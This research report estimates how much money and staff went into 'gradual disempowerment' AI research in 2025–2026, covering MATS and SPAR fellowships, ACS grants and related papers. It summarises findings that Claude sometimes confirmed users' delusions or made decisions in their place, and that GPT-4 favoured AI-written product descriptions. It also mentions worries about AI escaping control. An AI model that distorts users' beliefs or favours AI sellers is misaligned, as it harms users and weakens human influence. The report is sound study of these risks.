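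A third stream lists gradual disempowerment last among seven subjects, after topics such as forecasting, formal verification and coordination. Its mentor refers to Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, which suggests that the mentor is Deger Turan. A fellow could spend the whole programme proving that software works correctly, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone in this stream worked on gradual disempowerment. Another stream is about preserving checks and balances as governments adopt AI, including how the US Congress could oversee an executive branch that works much faster with AI's help. This falls within the definition of closely related work.

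MATS also has a mentor profile for Kulveit, but it lists no projects, dates or fellows, so it doesn't show how many people are working on gradual disempowerment with him.

### SPAR

Participants in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) work remotely for three months, usually for 5 to 20 hours a week, and many have no research experience. Mentors propose the projects and choose their mentees.

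Published figures for SPAR's autumn 2025 round vary. SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees between 15 September and 20 December. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the programme, later reported 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. The announcement of the closing demonstration day in December advertised over 90 projects. It isn't clear how many of the projects concerned gradual disempowerment.

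For spring 2026, SPAR invited mentors to propose anything that would help the arrival of transformative AI go well, and gave gradual disempowerment as one example, alongside technical AI safety, policy and AI welfare. The call therefore counts as labelled work, and its use of the term suggests that by late 2025 the organisers expected potential mentors to recognise it.

Only one of the 137 project descriptions SPAR listed for the round contains the words "gradual disempowerment". By comparison, SPAR counted about six projects on AI welfare and 11 on biosecurity, a subject it accepted for the first time that spring. Mentors may have proposed few projects on gradual disempowerment, or SPAR may have rejected some.

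The one labelled project is Alex Mark's "The Meiji Restoration and Gradual Disempowerment", a study of how Japan's samurai lost their position between 1868 and 1912. Mark wanted to identify the legal, economic and social mechanisms behind their decline and draw policy recommendations from them. Douglas had asked for historical cases of this kind, though Mark may have thought of this one independently. The comparison is apt because the new Japanese state replaced its hereditary warriors with a conscript army and so no longer depended on them. However, other Japanese people replaced the samurai, and former samurai could take up new occupations. In the Kulveit argument, AI would outcompete people in those occupations too.

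Elsa Donnat of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a related project on a constitutional right to "AI integrity". The right would protect a person's AI agents from tampering or guarantee that they are loyal to that person. Donnat is concerned that people will increasingly buy, sell and take part in democracy through agents that companies control. The Kulveit paper recommended AI delegates, and such a right could help keep them loyal to their users.

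Three other borderline projects deal with governing AI agents as economic actors, whether AI systems should have economic rights, and how AI affects people's ability to find the truth. Including them would bring the total to five of 137, or less than 4%. A study of whether British students are avoiding degrees that AI might devalue is less relevant, because it concerns career choices rather than people's influence over institutions.

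SPAR has since grown much larger. Kairos (2026) reported that the latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. Many applicants said that recent events had prompted their interest, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. Those events are reasons to worry about AI systems escaping control, so the surge in applications is weak evidence of growing interest in gradual disempowerment. Kairos also announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, but this is general AI safety funding.

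### Other programmes

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has run a fellowship track with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a project by Aron Vallinder, with Edward Hughes as mentor, on how norms of cooperation develop among AI agents. The agents played economic games, including some in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared good.

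Douglas's list includes experiments of this kind because he thinks researchers need to understand how ideas spread through groups of AI systems. As described, the project is about cooperation between AI systems, so it belongs to general AI safety. It would count as closely related if it studied how such norms reduce people's influence over culture.

AI Safety Camp and MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge, also let newcomers join research projects. The following list covers only MATS and SPAR, so it omits any relevant projects at AI Safety Camp or MARS.

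| Project or stream | Programme | Mentors | Level under the counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned Handover | MATS, summer 2025 | Krueger | Closely related |
| The Meiji Restoration and Gradual Disempowerment | SPAR, spring 2026 | Mark | Labelled |
| AI integrity | SPAR, spring 2026 | Donnat | Closely related |
| Economic disempowerment and the intelligence curse | MATS, autumn 2026 | Drago and Laine | Labelled |
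| Civilizational Alignment | MATS, autumn 2026 | Douglas and Duvenaud | Closely related |
| Forecasting, coordination and five other subjects | MATS, autumn 2026 | Probably Turan | Labelled, but only in part |
| Checks and balances in government | MATS, autumn 2026 | Not named | Closely related |

### How much work the places provide

The number of fellows in each of the four autumn streams isn't public. If each stream had two, eight people would have worked for ten weeks, or about 1.5 years of full-time work in total. Some mentors may have taken more fellows, and others none.

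Extensions could add more research time than the programme itself. MATS reported that about 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. At that rate, six of the eight would together add three to six person-years of work, nearly all of it in 2027. For the autumn cohort, MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension, or $92,160 for a full year. The number of extensions would therefore be a better guide to the subject's growth than the number of initial places.

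A SPAR project provides much less. The autumn 2025 round had about four mentees per project. If Mark also took four, and each worked 5 to 20 hours a week for 13 weeks, they supplied 260 to 1,040 hours in total. That is about an eighth to a half of a full-time year, and they would have spent some of it learning the subject.

Mentors add little to these totals. Over ten weeks, Drago and Laine would each spend five hours in scheduled meetings with a fellow, plus any time spent on messages and comments. SPAR asks mentors for two to ten hours a week. Mark and Donnat were each listed on a second project in the same round. Some streams are also listed twice, since MATS's *Policy and Governance* track repeats the Drago and Laine stream and the one on checks and balances.

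There is little public data on how many participants stay in the field, and none specifically on gradual disempowerment. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. A fellow who studied basic income and then took a job testing AI models for dangerous abilities would count towards that 75% despite no longer working on gradual disempowerment. Kairos found about 80 people who moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in at least one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to find them and checked each one by hand, so the figure is probably an undercount. Kairos believes its programmes were largely responsible for many of these moves, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish.

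The careers of Laine and Douglas show that a fellowship can lead to work on gradual disempowerment. Laine did AI safety research at MATS before he co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and co-founded Workshop Labs, which has since joined Thinking Machines. Douglas was a fellow in the fourth MATS cohort, four cohorts before the summer 2025 one, and describes it as his first real experience of research. He later co-wrote the Kulveit paper, became a senior researcher at ACS and returned to MATS as a mentor. They are exceptions, because MATS invites few former fellows back to lead a stream on their own ideas. Douglas's fellowship project was about theories of agency for AI systems that make predictions, so a count of fellowship places by subject at the time would not have listed his under gradual disempowerment.

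## What the researchers had published by late 2026

By late 2026, members of ACS, workshop organisers and former fellows had produced at least four substantial pieces of work relevant to gradual disempowerment: a study of conversations with Claude, an experiment on how AI systems choose between products, a language model trained on old text, and a mathematical model of government. Publications are a useful check on whether money and staff really moved into the field, because they show how people spent their time.

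### Conversations with Claude

The largest body of data comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which Douglas and Duvenaud wrote with two Anthropic researchers. It uses conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The scales measured the potential for Claude to distort a user's beliefs, to make moral judgements in the user's place, and to take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test of agreement because each scale has only four levels.

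Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software development. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%). Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

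The finding closest to the Kulveit argument is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Consumer choice is one of the ways people keep companies working in their interests, and it works badly if customers reward an assistant for flattering their delusions. There is less evidence that such ratings distort the training of AI models. The researchers used a standard preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. The share of disempowering answers barely changed.

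Disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The cause is unclear. New versions of Claude may have contributed, the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Under the study's definition, a person is empowered if she sees the world accurately and acts on her own values, even if she gets little of what she wants. An unemployed citizen whose government ignores her could therefore not count as disempowered.

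### AI systems that prefer AI writing

ACS had tested one economic mechanism before the Kulveit paper. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether language models favour things that other language models have described. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Böhm were three of its six authors.

The team took 109 products from a shopping website and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a new description of each. They showed a model the human and AI descriptions of the same product and asked it which to choose, repeating every question with the order reversed. GPT-4 chose the version with GPT-4's description 88% of the time under one set of writing instructions and 87% under another. Research assistants who didn't know which description was AI-written preferred GPT-4's 28% of the time.

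A second experiment used abstracts of scientific papers. GPT-4 favoured its own abstracts 77% of the time, but the research assistants also favoured them 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may have written better ones. Laurito and colleagues called that result inconclusive and warned that their human sample was small. The models are also now several generations old.

If AI purchasing agents behave this way, a human seller could lose customers to an AI seller offering the same product. People would then lose economic influence faster than one would expect from comparing quality and price. The experiment fits the definition of closely related work, but it came out in July 2024, six months before the Kulveit paper, and none of the staff time behind it was additional.

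### The missing index

In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that Turan and some others were trying to measure disempowerment more directly by making a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index resembles the set of indicators that Douglas most wanted to work on himself. Duvenaud thought it would be very hard to make, because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and then asking what would have happened otherwise.

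No index of that name appears to have come out by early December 2026. Turan's forecasting platform, Metaculus, has produced two projects that could be mistaken for it. One is the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws* that May. Its forecasts include a possible fall in overall employment by 2035 and more pressure on entry-level workers. Employment is relevant, but people could keep their jobs and lose their influence, or the reverse. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the share of people in work might not be the right thing to ask about.

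The other is a Democracy Threat Index, built from 153 forecasting questions about the United States. In one example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, 86 forecasters had assigned a 3.5% chance to a party excluding a rival candidate from a state ballot during 2026. The index rises when such probabilities rise. It would rise in the same way under an ordinary authoritarian politician as under a government that no longer needed its citizens, so a rise wouldn't show whether AI was responsible.

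The website *Tracking AI Influence* mentions gradual disempowerment by name and gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. These indicators track the spread of AI. An index of gradual disempowerment would also need to measure whether institutions still do what people want, because a hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis may still follow the wishes of its patients and doctors.

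### A language model from 1930

Duvenaud's other project also began from the difficulty of knowing which statistics to forecast. He suggested to Wiblin that a language model could instead predict something looser, such as a future newspaper headline. To test this, researchers would train a model only on text up to 1930 and measure the probability it assigned to headlines from 1940. Once they had improved the method using past data, they could apply it to a current model to forecast 2035.

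Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the first large version, talkie, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The team measured how well talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The text became harder to predict for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off.

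One would expect this result from any model with information about the past but not the future. It doesn't yet show that talkie can forecast, and Levine and colleagues describe the test as an early attempt. They also found that the training text contained some later facts. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so a correct prediction of any of these could be recall. Poor scans are another obstacle. In controlled tests, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

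The announcement presents talkie as a way to study forecasting, invention and how language models generalise. It doesn't mention disempowerment, and only the interview connects the project to that topic. The announcement acknowledges funding and computing power from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic but gives no amounts.

### Sahoo's model of government

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is the only paper here that clearly came from a fellow. Sahoo gives his position as a fellow of MARS, the Cambridge mentoring programme. He argues that governments prioritise visible crises over slow, hidden dangers, and that AI systems built to attract attention will make this worse. In his account, officials then hand more decisions to AI because people are too slow, and lose the expertise they would need to take those decisions back.

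Sahoo turns this into an equation for human capacity, *C*, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and *α* is a further loss that applies only when capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. With these values, an institution that delegated everything and left its staff idle would keep 83% of its capacity after one year and about 16% after ten.

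In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls past the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term planning delay it to about 38. Only a combination of measures, including decisions that must involve human deliberation, leads to recovery. Changing the rate of loss moves the point of no return to anywhere from 8 to 50 years, but capacity always reaches it, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

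The equation nearly guarantees that conclusion, because the factor in brackets can never exceed 1 and capacity can therefore only fall or stay level. It has no term for training new staff. Every version Sahoo tested had positive rates of loss, so the only open question was how long the decline would take. The recovery he reports must come from something the published equation leaves out.

The evidence for the rates is also poor. Sahoo cites a psychology paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* to support a loss of 10–20% a month in complex skills. His historical test uses US federal spending on prevention, which he says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of the federal budget to 52%. If $150 billion were 86% of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion in 2007, but the government spent more than $2.7 trillion that year.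 The percentages may refer to some smaller total, but as they stand they can't confirm the model.

The paper is still useful as a list of things a government could start measuring now. Sahoo proposes tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, how long experts stay in jobs concerned with prevention, and how much slower human decisions are than AI ones.

### Which parts of the agenda have results

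Other researchers have proposed ways to fill some of the gaps. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend monitoring how many members of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a matter, are human. They also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people. Their publisher, the RAND Corporation, is a large American research institute outside the small community around ACS, so their interest is stronger evidence than another paper by a workshop speaker would be.

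*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines one person's disempowerment exactly, as what she could achieve without an AI adviser minus what she can expect to achieve while responding to its advice. A positive number means the adviser has disempowered her. The model measures both outcomes against her original goals and leaves out cases where the AI changes what she wants, which are central to the cultural part of the Kulveit argument.

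*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) comes closer to showing a social effect. It simulates an AI assistant helping one person in simple computer-generated worlds that also contain a bystander. The bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds when the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out its user's goal, and in 27% when it instead tried to increase its user's power to act. This supports the Kulveit paper's claim that making each AI serve its user isn't enough, though only in a toy setting.

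Proposals are easier to find than tests of them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reasons to do so. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of gradual disempowerment, because the values people use to govern the economy and the state form there. On ecosystem alignment, Sahoo's bibliography lists *Full-stack alignment*, a 2025 paper on aligning AI and institutions together. Its 33 authors include Duvenaud and at least four people from the Vancouver and San Diego programmes.

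| Area of the 2025 agenda | Data or experiments | Formal models and simulations | Essays and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence | *Who's in Charge?*; Laurito and colleagues | *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*; Moon and Boudreaux | None |
| Limiting AI's influence | None | None | *Token Taxes*; *Memetic Capture* |
| Strengthening human control | None | Sahoo | None |
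| Aligning whole systems | None | *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | *Full-stack alignment* |

"None" means only that these works include no example. Economists have long studied taxes, and political scientists have tested ways of giving citizens more say, but for other reasons. No one seems to have tested whether any such remedy would keep working once a state no longer needed its people. The definition of gradual disempowerment is also unsettled. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which appeared 17 months after the Kulveit paper, still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines the term, even for military AI alone.

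### Employers, citations and delays

A paper's authorship doesn't reliably show who paid for it. Sharma and McCain did the Claude study as Anthropic employees, and only a company with access to those conversations could have supplied the data. Anthropic has reasons to learn how Claude affects users whether or not it worries about gradual disempowerment. It also has a commercial interest in reassuring results, although several of this study's results were not reassuring. Douglas listed both ACS and the University of Toronto as affiliations, so the paper would appear in the output of three organisations. Sahoo thanked the AI company Martian and two individuals for financial support, so his fellowship may have paid for little of the work.

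Citations of the Kulveit paper are even less reliable as a measure of activity. The token tax paper covers gradual disempowerment in one subsection, as the third of its economic risks, and the arms control paper covers it in part of one section. The token tax paper supports its point by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared a good deal of their oil income with citizens. A close study of the subject would have to explain why they shared it. Critics also cite the Kulveit paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects to gradual scenarios, but a citation count would treat it as support.

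A lack of papers can be equally misleading, because research often takes a year or more to appear. ACS advertised its fellowship only in October 2025, so a fellow who started in early 2026 and spent a year on a historical study would publish in 2027. The autumn 2026 MATS programme, which included the stream led by Drago and Laine, ended on 4 December, so any papers by its fellows were unlikely to be out yet.

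## How much money and how many people moved

In 2025, work labelled as gradual disempowerment research probably took the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 full-time staff and cost between about $130,000 and $1 million. Closely related work was several times larger, at the equivalent of roughly 3 to 24 full-time staff. Many of these people had worked on similar questions before the Kulveit paper appeared, so the increase in effort was smaller than these totals. The ranges are wide because hardly anyone publishes how researchers divide their time, so the estimates rely on guesses.

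### What the ACS grant can pay for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation for ACS is the largest documented sum with a clear link to gradual disempowerment research. The fund recommended $400,000 without conditions, and the total reaches $706,000 only if ACS raised enough from other donors. ACS may spend the grant as it likes, so the amount to count also depends on how much of its work is about gradual disempowerment. Only one of the three kinds of role it advertised in October 2025 was on this subject. Counting a third of the grant is therefore a reasonable illustration, although the advertisement shows what ACS wants to do next rather than how it spends its time now.

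| Share of the grant counted | No matching money | All the matching money |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $133,000 | $235,000 |
| All of it | $400,000 | $706,000 |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, mainly because of the share of the group's work, which changes the total by a factor of three. The matching pledge changes it by a factor of less than two.

Staff time gives another way to estimate the share. At a guess, the six known contributors to ACS's work might supply between 1 and 3.25 full-time equivalents on gradual disempowerment. If all six work full time for the group, the subject takes up 17% to 54% of their work, which corresponds to $67,000 to $382,000 of the grant. By this method, a third of the grant seems a reasonable estimate, while the whole grant seems too high.

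On a strict reading of the counting rule, labelled funding in 2025 was zero. SFF describes the grant as general support, and no known grant from that year names gradual disempowerment in its description. The zero mainly shows that searching grant databases for the term is unreliable, since the group that led the work on the original paper clearly spends something on the subject.

ACS Research advertised pay of $80,000–300,000, so the unconditional $400,000 would cover 1.3 to 5 years of salary, or 1.0 to 3.8 years assuming overheads such as travel and office space add 30%. A third of the $400,000 would cover 0.4 to 1.7 years before overheads. The full $706,000 could in theory cover 8.8 years, but only if ACS claimed the entire match, spent all the money on gradual disempowerment and paid everyone the minimum.

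### Labelled work in 2025

SFF recommended the ACS grant in September 2025, so much of it probably paid for work in 2026. An estimate of the work people did in 2025 therefore has to start from a count of people. The table below lists each person once, however many employers or activities they had. All the shares of time are guesses.

| People | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six contributors to ACS's work | 1.0 | 3.25 | Kulveit at a half or three-quarters of his time, the others at a tenth or a half |
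| Raymond Douglas | 0.25 | 0.75 | A quarter or three-quarters of his time |
| David Duvenaud | 0.2 | 0.5 | One day a week or half his time |
| Other authors, essayists and part-time students | 0.05 | 0.5 | Under three weeks or six months in total |
| **Full-time equivalents** | **1.5** | **5.0** | |

Douglas has his own row because he works at ACS but isn't among the six people on the university's web page. His row and Duvenaud's include the time they spent organising workshops. That time is strictly closely related work, but separating it would barely change the total. The fellowship ACS advertised adds nothing to the total because there is no sign that anyone had started it by the end of the year.

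If a year of a researcher's time costs $100,000 to $200,000, which is within ACS's advertised pay range, the work cost between $150,000 and $1 million. The ACS grant can't be added to this cost because the grant pays some of the same people. The lowest and highest figures from the two estimates give an overall range of about $130,000 to $1 million.

Counting people would make the field look larger than counting the time they spent on it. The six ACS contributors plus Douglas, Duvenaud, Krueger and Turan make ten people, and a few essayists and students might bring the number to 15 or 20. At the low estimate, the average person in a group of 15 spent a tenth of the year on the subject.

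### Closely related work in 2025

The main uncertainty here is how many academics to include. An economist who models wages after AGI meets the definition, while one who measures the effect of chatbots on call centres probably doesn't, and no register distinguishes the two kinds of work. The low estimate assumes 10 academics who each spend a fifth of their time on qualifying work, and the high estimate assumes 40 who each spend a quarter.

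Staff numbers for four of the organisations come from a field-wide count made in September 2025. In that count, the AI Objectives Institute had the equivalent of 16 full-time staff, Forethought had eight, the Meaning Alignment Institute had three and Formation Research had two. The count didn't include the Windfall Trust, so its row is a guess.

| Source of work | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
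| Academics | 2.0 | 10.0 | Ten at a fifth of their time or 40 at a quarter |
| AI Objectives Institute | 0 | 4.0 | None of its work or a quarter |
| Windfall Trust | 0.5 | 3.0 | A guess |
| Meaning Alignment Institute and Formation Research | 0 | 2.5 | None of their work or half |
| Forethought | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5% or 25% of its work |
| Drago and Laine's essays | 0.2 | 1.0 | Ten weeks or a year in total |
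| Workshop audiences in Vancouver and San Diego | 0 | 0.8 | Already in other rows, or 100 other people at each event |
| "Unplanned Handover" at MATS | 0.2 | 0.5 | Twelve weeks or six months |
| Anthropic staff on the study of Claude | 0 | 0.5 | Excluded, or two people for three months each |
| **Full-time equivalents** | **3.3** | **24.3** | |

The table leaves out speakers' preparation time, because many speakers are already counted in other rows and the rest would add only a few weeks. It also leaves out engineers at Workshop Labs, because they were building a product. The total would be higher if building AI tools for individuals counted as research on gradual disempowerment.

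At the same cost per year of work, closely related research would have cost between $0.3 million and $4.9 million. Documented grants account for much less of it. Applying the table's shares to SFF's 2025 recommendations gives $5,000–26,000 for Forethought and up to $75,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute. The two most relevant projects from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 call could add as much as $1 million, if both received the largest expected award and spent it within the year. Universities probably paid for most of the remainder through ordinary salaries, which a search of grants would miss.

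### The rest of AI safety

These sums are very small compared with funding for AI safety as a whole. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists what 13 funders expect to give in 2026 and what 11 of them gave in 2025, which adds up to about $566 million. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, bases its figures on grant databases, job advertisements, public statements and some private communications, and describes many of them as best guesses.

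The $566 million total counts some money twice, because one funder gives to another. Multi-year grants, such as Coefficient Giving's three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, can also make a year's spending look larger than it was. The table has no 2025 figure for two funders, Astralis and the German GTR AI Safety Fund, and leaves out the Future of Life Institute's $7.08 million in grants that year.

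Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of the total. It later said it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2025. Using that narrower figure reduces the total to about $508 million, which hardly changes the comparison with funding for gradual disempowerment research.

The September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents remains the most useful comparison for staff. It covered 68 active technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. This method produces both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, a technical organisation, appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said his group had about 18 technical staff, while the count listed 10. A Cambridge institute was listed with 25 staff, but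 one of its researchers thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

| 2025 | Whole field | Labelled work | Closely related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $566 million | $0.13–1.0 million (0.02–0.18%) | $0.3–4.9 million (0.06–0.9%) |
| Full-time equivalents | About 1,100 | 1.5–5.0 (0.14–0.45%) | 3.3–24.3 (0.3–2.2%) |

The percentages are rough because the estimates for gradual disempowerment cover the cost of people's time, while the field's total covers grants. Dividing $566 million by 1,100 people gives more than $500,000 each, far more than most of them can have earned. Some of the money paid for training and computing, some was for spending in later years, and some went to people not included in the staff count, which would also leave out many academics. In an automated count of AI safety papers, only 150 of the 954 from 2026 were linked to a known safety organisation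 or funder.

ACS's full recommendation was 2.4% of the roughly $29 million that JuanGarcia assigned to AI in SFF's 2025 round. The UK's AI Security Institute has £27 million for alignment research and has announced 60 awards. If all the money went to those projects, the average award would be £450,000, or about $585,000 at $1.30 to the pound. ACS's unconditional money for all its lines of research was less than that.

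### The counts from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how many people work on gradual disempowerment, and its list of four organisations (ACS, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving) is only a guide for job seekers. Adding up their employees would greatly overstate the number, because Coefficient alone has 217 staff, about 75 of whom work on AI by Manifund's estimate. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Coefficient is its largest funder, so the two organisations' views of the field aren't fully independent, though that is no reason to distrust the list.

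In December 2025, Hadshar wrote for the charity in *Extreme power concentration* that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations were working on AI-driven power concentration, and that fewer did so full time. This is not a headcount for gradual disempowerment, though the two subjects share authors, funders and part of an argument.

But Hadshar's profile covers only cases in which a small group of humans ends up in control, and explicitly excludes gradual disempowerment in which AI systems end up with the power. Her count therefore includes people who don't study gradual disempowerment, such as an engineer who looks for secret loyalties in military AI, and leaves out people who do, such as someone who studies how AI companions change a culture. This means a few dozen isn't an upper limit on the number of people studying gradual disempowerment.

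The units also differ. If "a few dozen" means 36 people, they amount to 12 full-time equivalents if each spends a third of their time on power concentration, or 3.6 if each spends a tenth. Hadshar doesn't list the people or explain how she counted them, so nobody can exclude those already counted in the tables above.

### How much was additional

ACS received its largest early grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) before anyone used the term "gradual disempowerment" for its work. In the first half of 2022, SFF (2022) recommended $425,000 in general support for the group, the seventh largest of 32 recommendations and about 5% of the money listed. The amount was slightly more than the unconditional part of the 2025 grant.

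| SFF round | Without conditions | Matching pledge | ACS's share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $425,000 | None | 5% |
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed Grants | $243,500 | None | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $400,000 | $306,000 | 2.1% |
| 2026 Main Round | $1,352,000 | $228,000 | 2.5% |

The group received less in 2024 than in any other year in the table, so comparing 2025 with 2024 alone exaggerates the growth in funding. The three earlier rounds average about $244,000. Funding in 2025 exceeded that average by $156,000 without matching money and by $462,000 with all of it. Without matching money, the 2025 total was no larger than the 2022 grant.

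If only a third of the increase counts, in proportion to ACS's work on gradual disempowerment, the amount is between $0 and $214,000, depending on the baseline year and the amount of matching money. The top figure uses the low 2024 grant as its baseline, so $50,000–150,000 is more plausible. Even that may be too high, because ACS may have had grants from other SFF rounds in 2022 and 2023, and some of Tallinn's 2025 money may have replaced another donor's support.

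A similar test for people gives about 0.2 to 2.6 additional full-time equivalents in 2025. The estimate is 0.2 if the ACS contributors would have done the same work anyway and half of Douglas's and Duvenaud's time was new to the subject. It rises to 2.6 if a quarter of the ACS time and all the other labelled work were new. The lower half of the range seems more likely because Kulveit and Gavenčiak had been studying related questions since 2022.

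Almost none of the closely related work can be confidently attributed to the new interest in gradual disempowerment. The workshop audiences are the clearest exception, because they wouldn't otherwise have spent the day on the subject. Their time adds up to less than one full-time equivalent, though, and they spent it listening rather than doing research.

### How the picture changed in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results of its 2026 Main Round on 30 September. It lists $730,000 for ACS from Jaan Tallinn, a further $228,000 from him as a matching pledge, and $622,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and is, with Cari Tuna, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. The total is $1.58 million, more than double the 2025 recommendation for ACS.

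Part of the increase came from a second funder, which helped almost double the round to $63.13 million. Tallinn's contribution is a fairer measure, because his budget barely changed, from $34.33 million in 2025 to $34.10 million in 2026. His total for ACS still rose by 36%, from $706,000 to $958,000. This is good evidence of growing confidence in the group, but weaker evidence of interest in gradual disempowerment, since ACS also studies the psychology and behaviour of AI systems.

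The estimate ranges from $451,000, which counts a third of the unconditional money, to $1.58 million, which counts the whole recommendation. The high figure would rise to $1.68 million if it included a $100,000 recommendation for "GD Research". "GD" may stand for gradual disempowerment, but SFF doesn't explain the initials. Most of this money can only pay for work in 2027, and some of it may never arrive. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation to one researcher after announcing it, and revisions since September have cut the round's total by about $1.4 million.

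The AI Objectives Institute, which was not on the 2025 list, received $312,000 in the 2026 list, down from $538,000 in 2024. The Meaning Alignment Institute received $157,000, almost the same as in the two previous years, and the Windfall Trust received $16,000. Forethought and Metaculus were on the 2025 list but not the 2026 list.

Labelled working time probably grew to between 2 and 8 full-time equivalents in 2026. This estimate keeps the 2025 range, assuming that people already in the field didn't cut back, and adds up to 0.9 for an ACS fellow who might have started in February, 0.2 to 0.8 for MATS fellows, 0.1 to 0.5 for the SPAR project on Japan, and 0.2 to 1.0 for outside papers that name the subject. These additions total 0.5 to 3.2 full-time equivalents, mostly from short fellowships and papers that cover gradual disempowerment alongside other subjects.

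AI safety funding grew faster than ACS's did. Manifund's expected figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. ACS's full recommendation fell from about 0.12% of the field's funding to 0.09%. The 2026 total overstates AI safety funding, because $1 billion of it is Coefficient's planned spending on catastrophic risks of all kinds. Removing $250 million of that would raise ACS's share only to about 0.10%.

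### Whether the sums were too small

Small sums may be right for a subject whose researchers don't yet agree on what to do. 80,000 Hours thinks it's unclear which interventions are best and advises starting with research that clarifies the problem. A few people with freedom to think can do much of that work at low cost. Large grants would have required funders to choose among untested remedies, and the new organisations would have had a reason to defend the remedy they were set up to promote. Hadshar makes a similar argument about power concentration. She thinks badly executed plans could backfire and that most people should keep the risk in mind without working on it directly.

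The problem may also need little dedicated work. 80,000 Hours takes seriously the objection that if researchers prevent AI takeover, advanced AI systems might help people manage the slower changes that follow. On that view, money spent on gradual disempowerment research in 2025 might have done more good in technical alignment.

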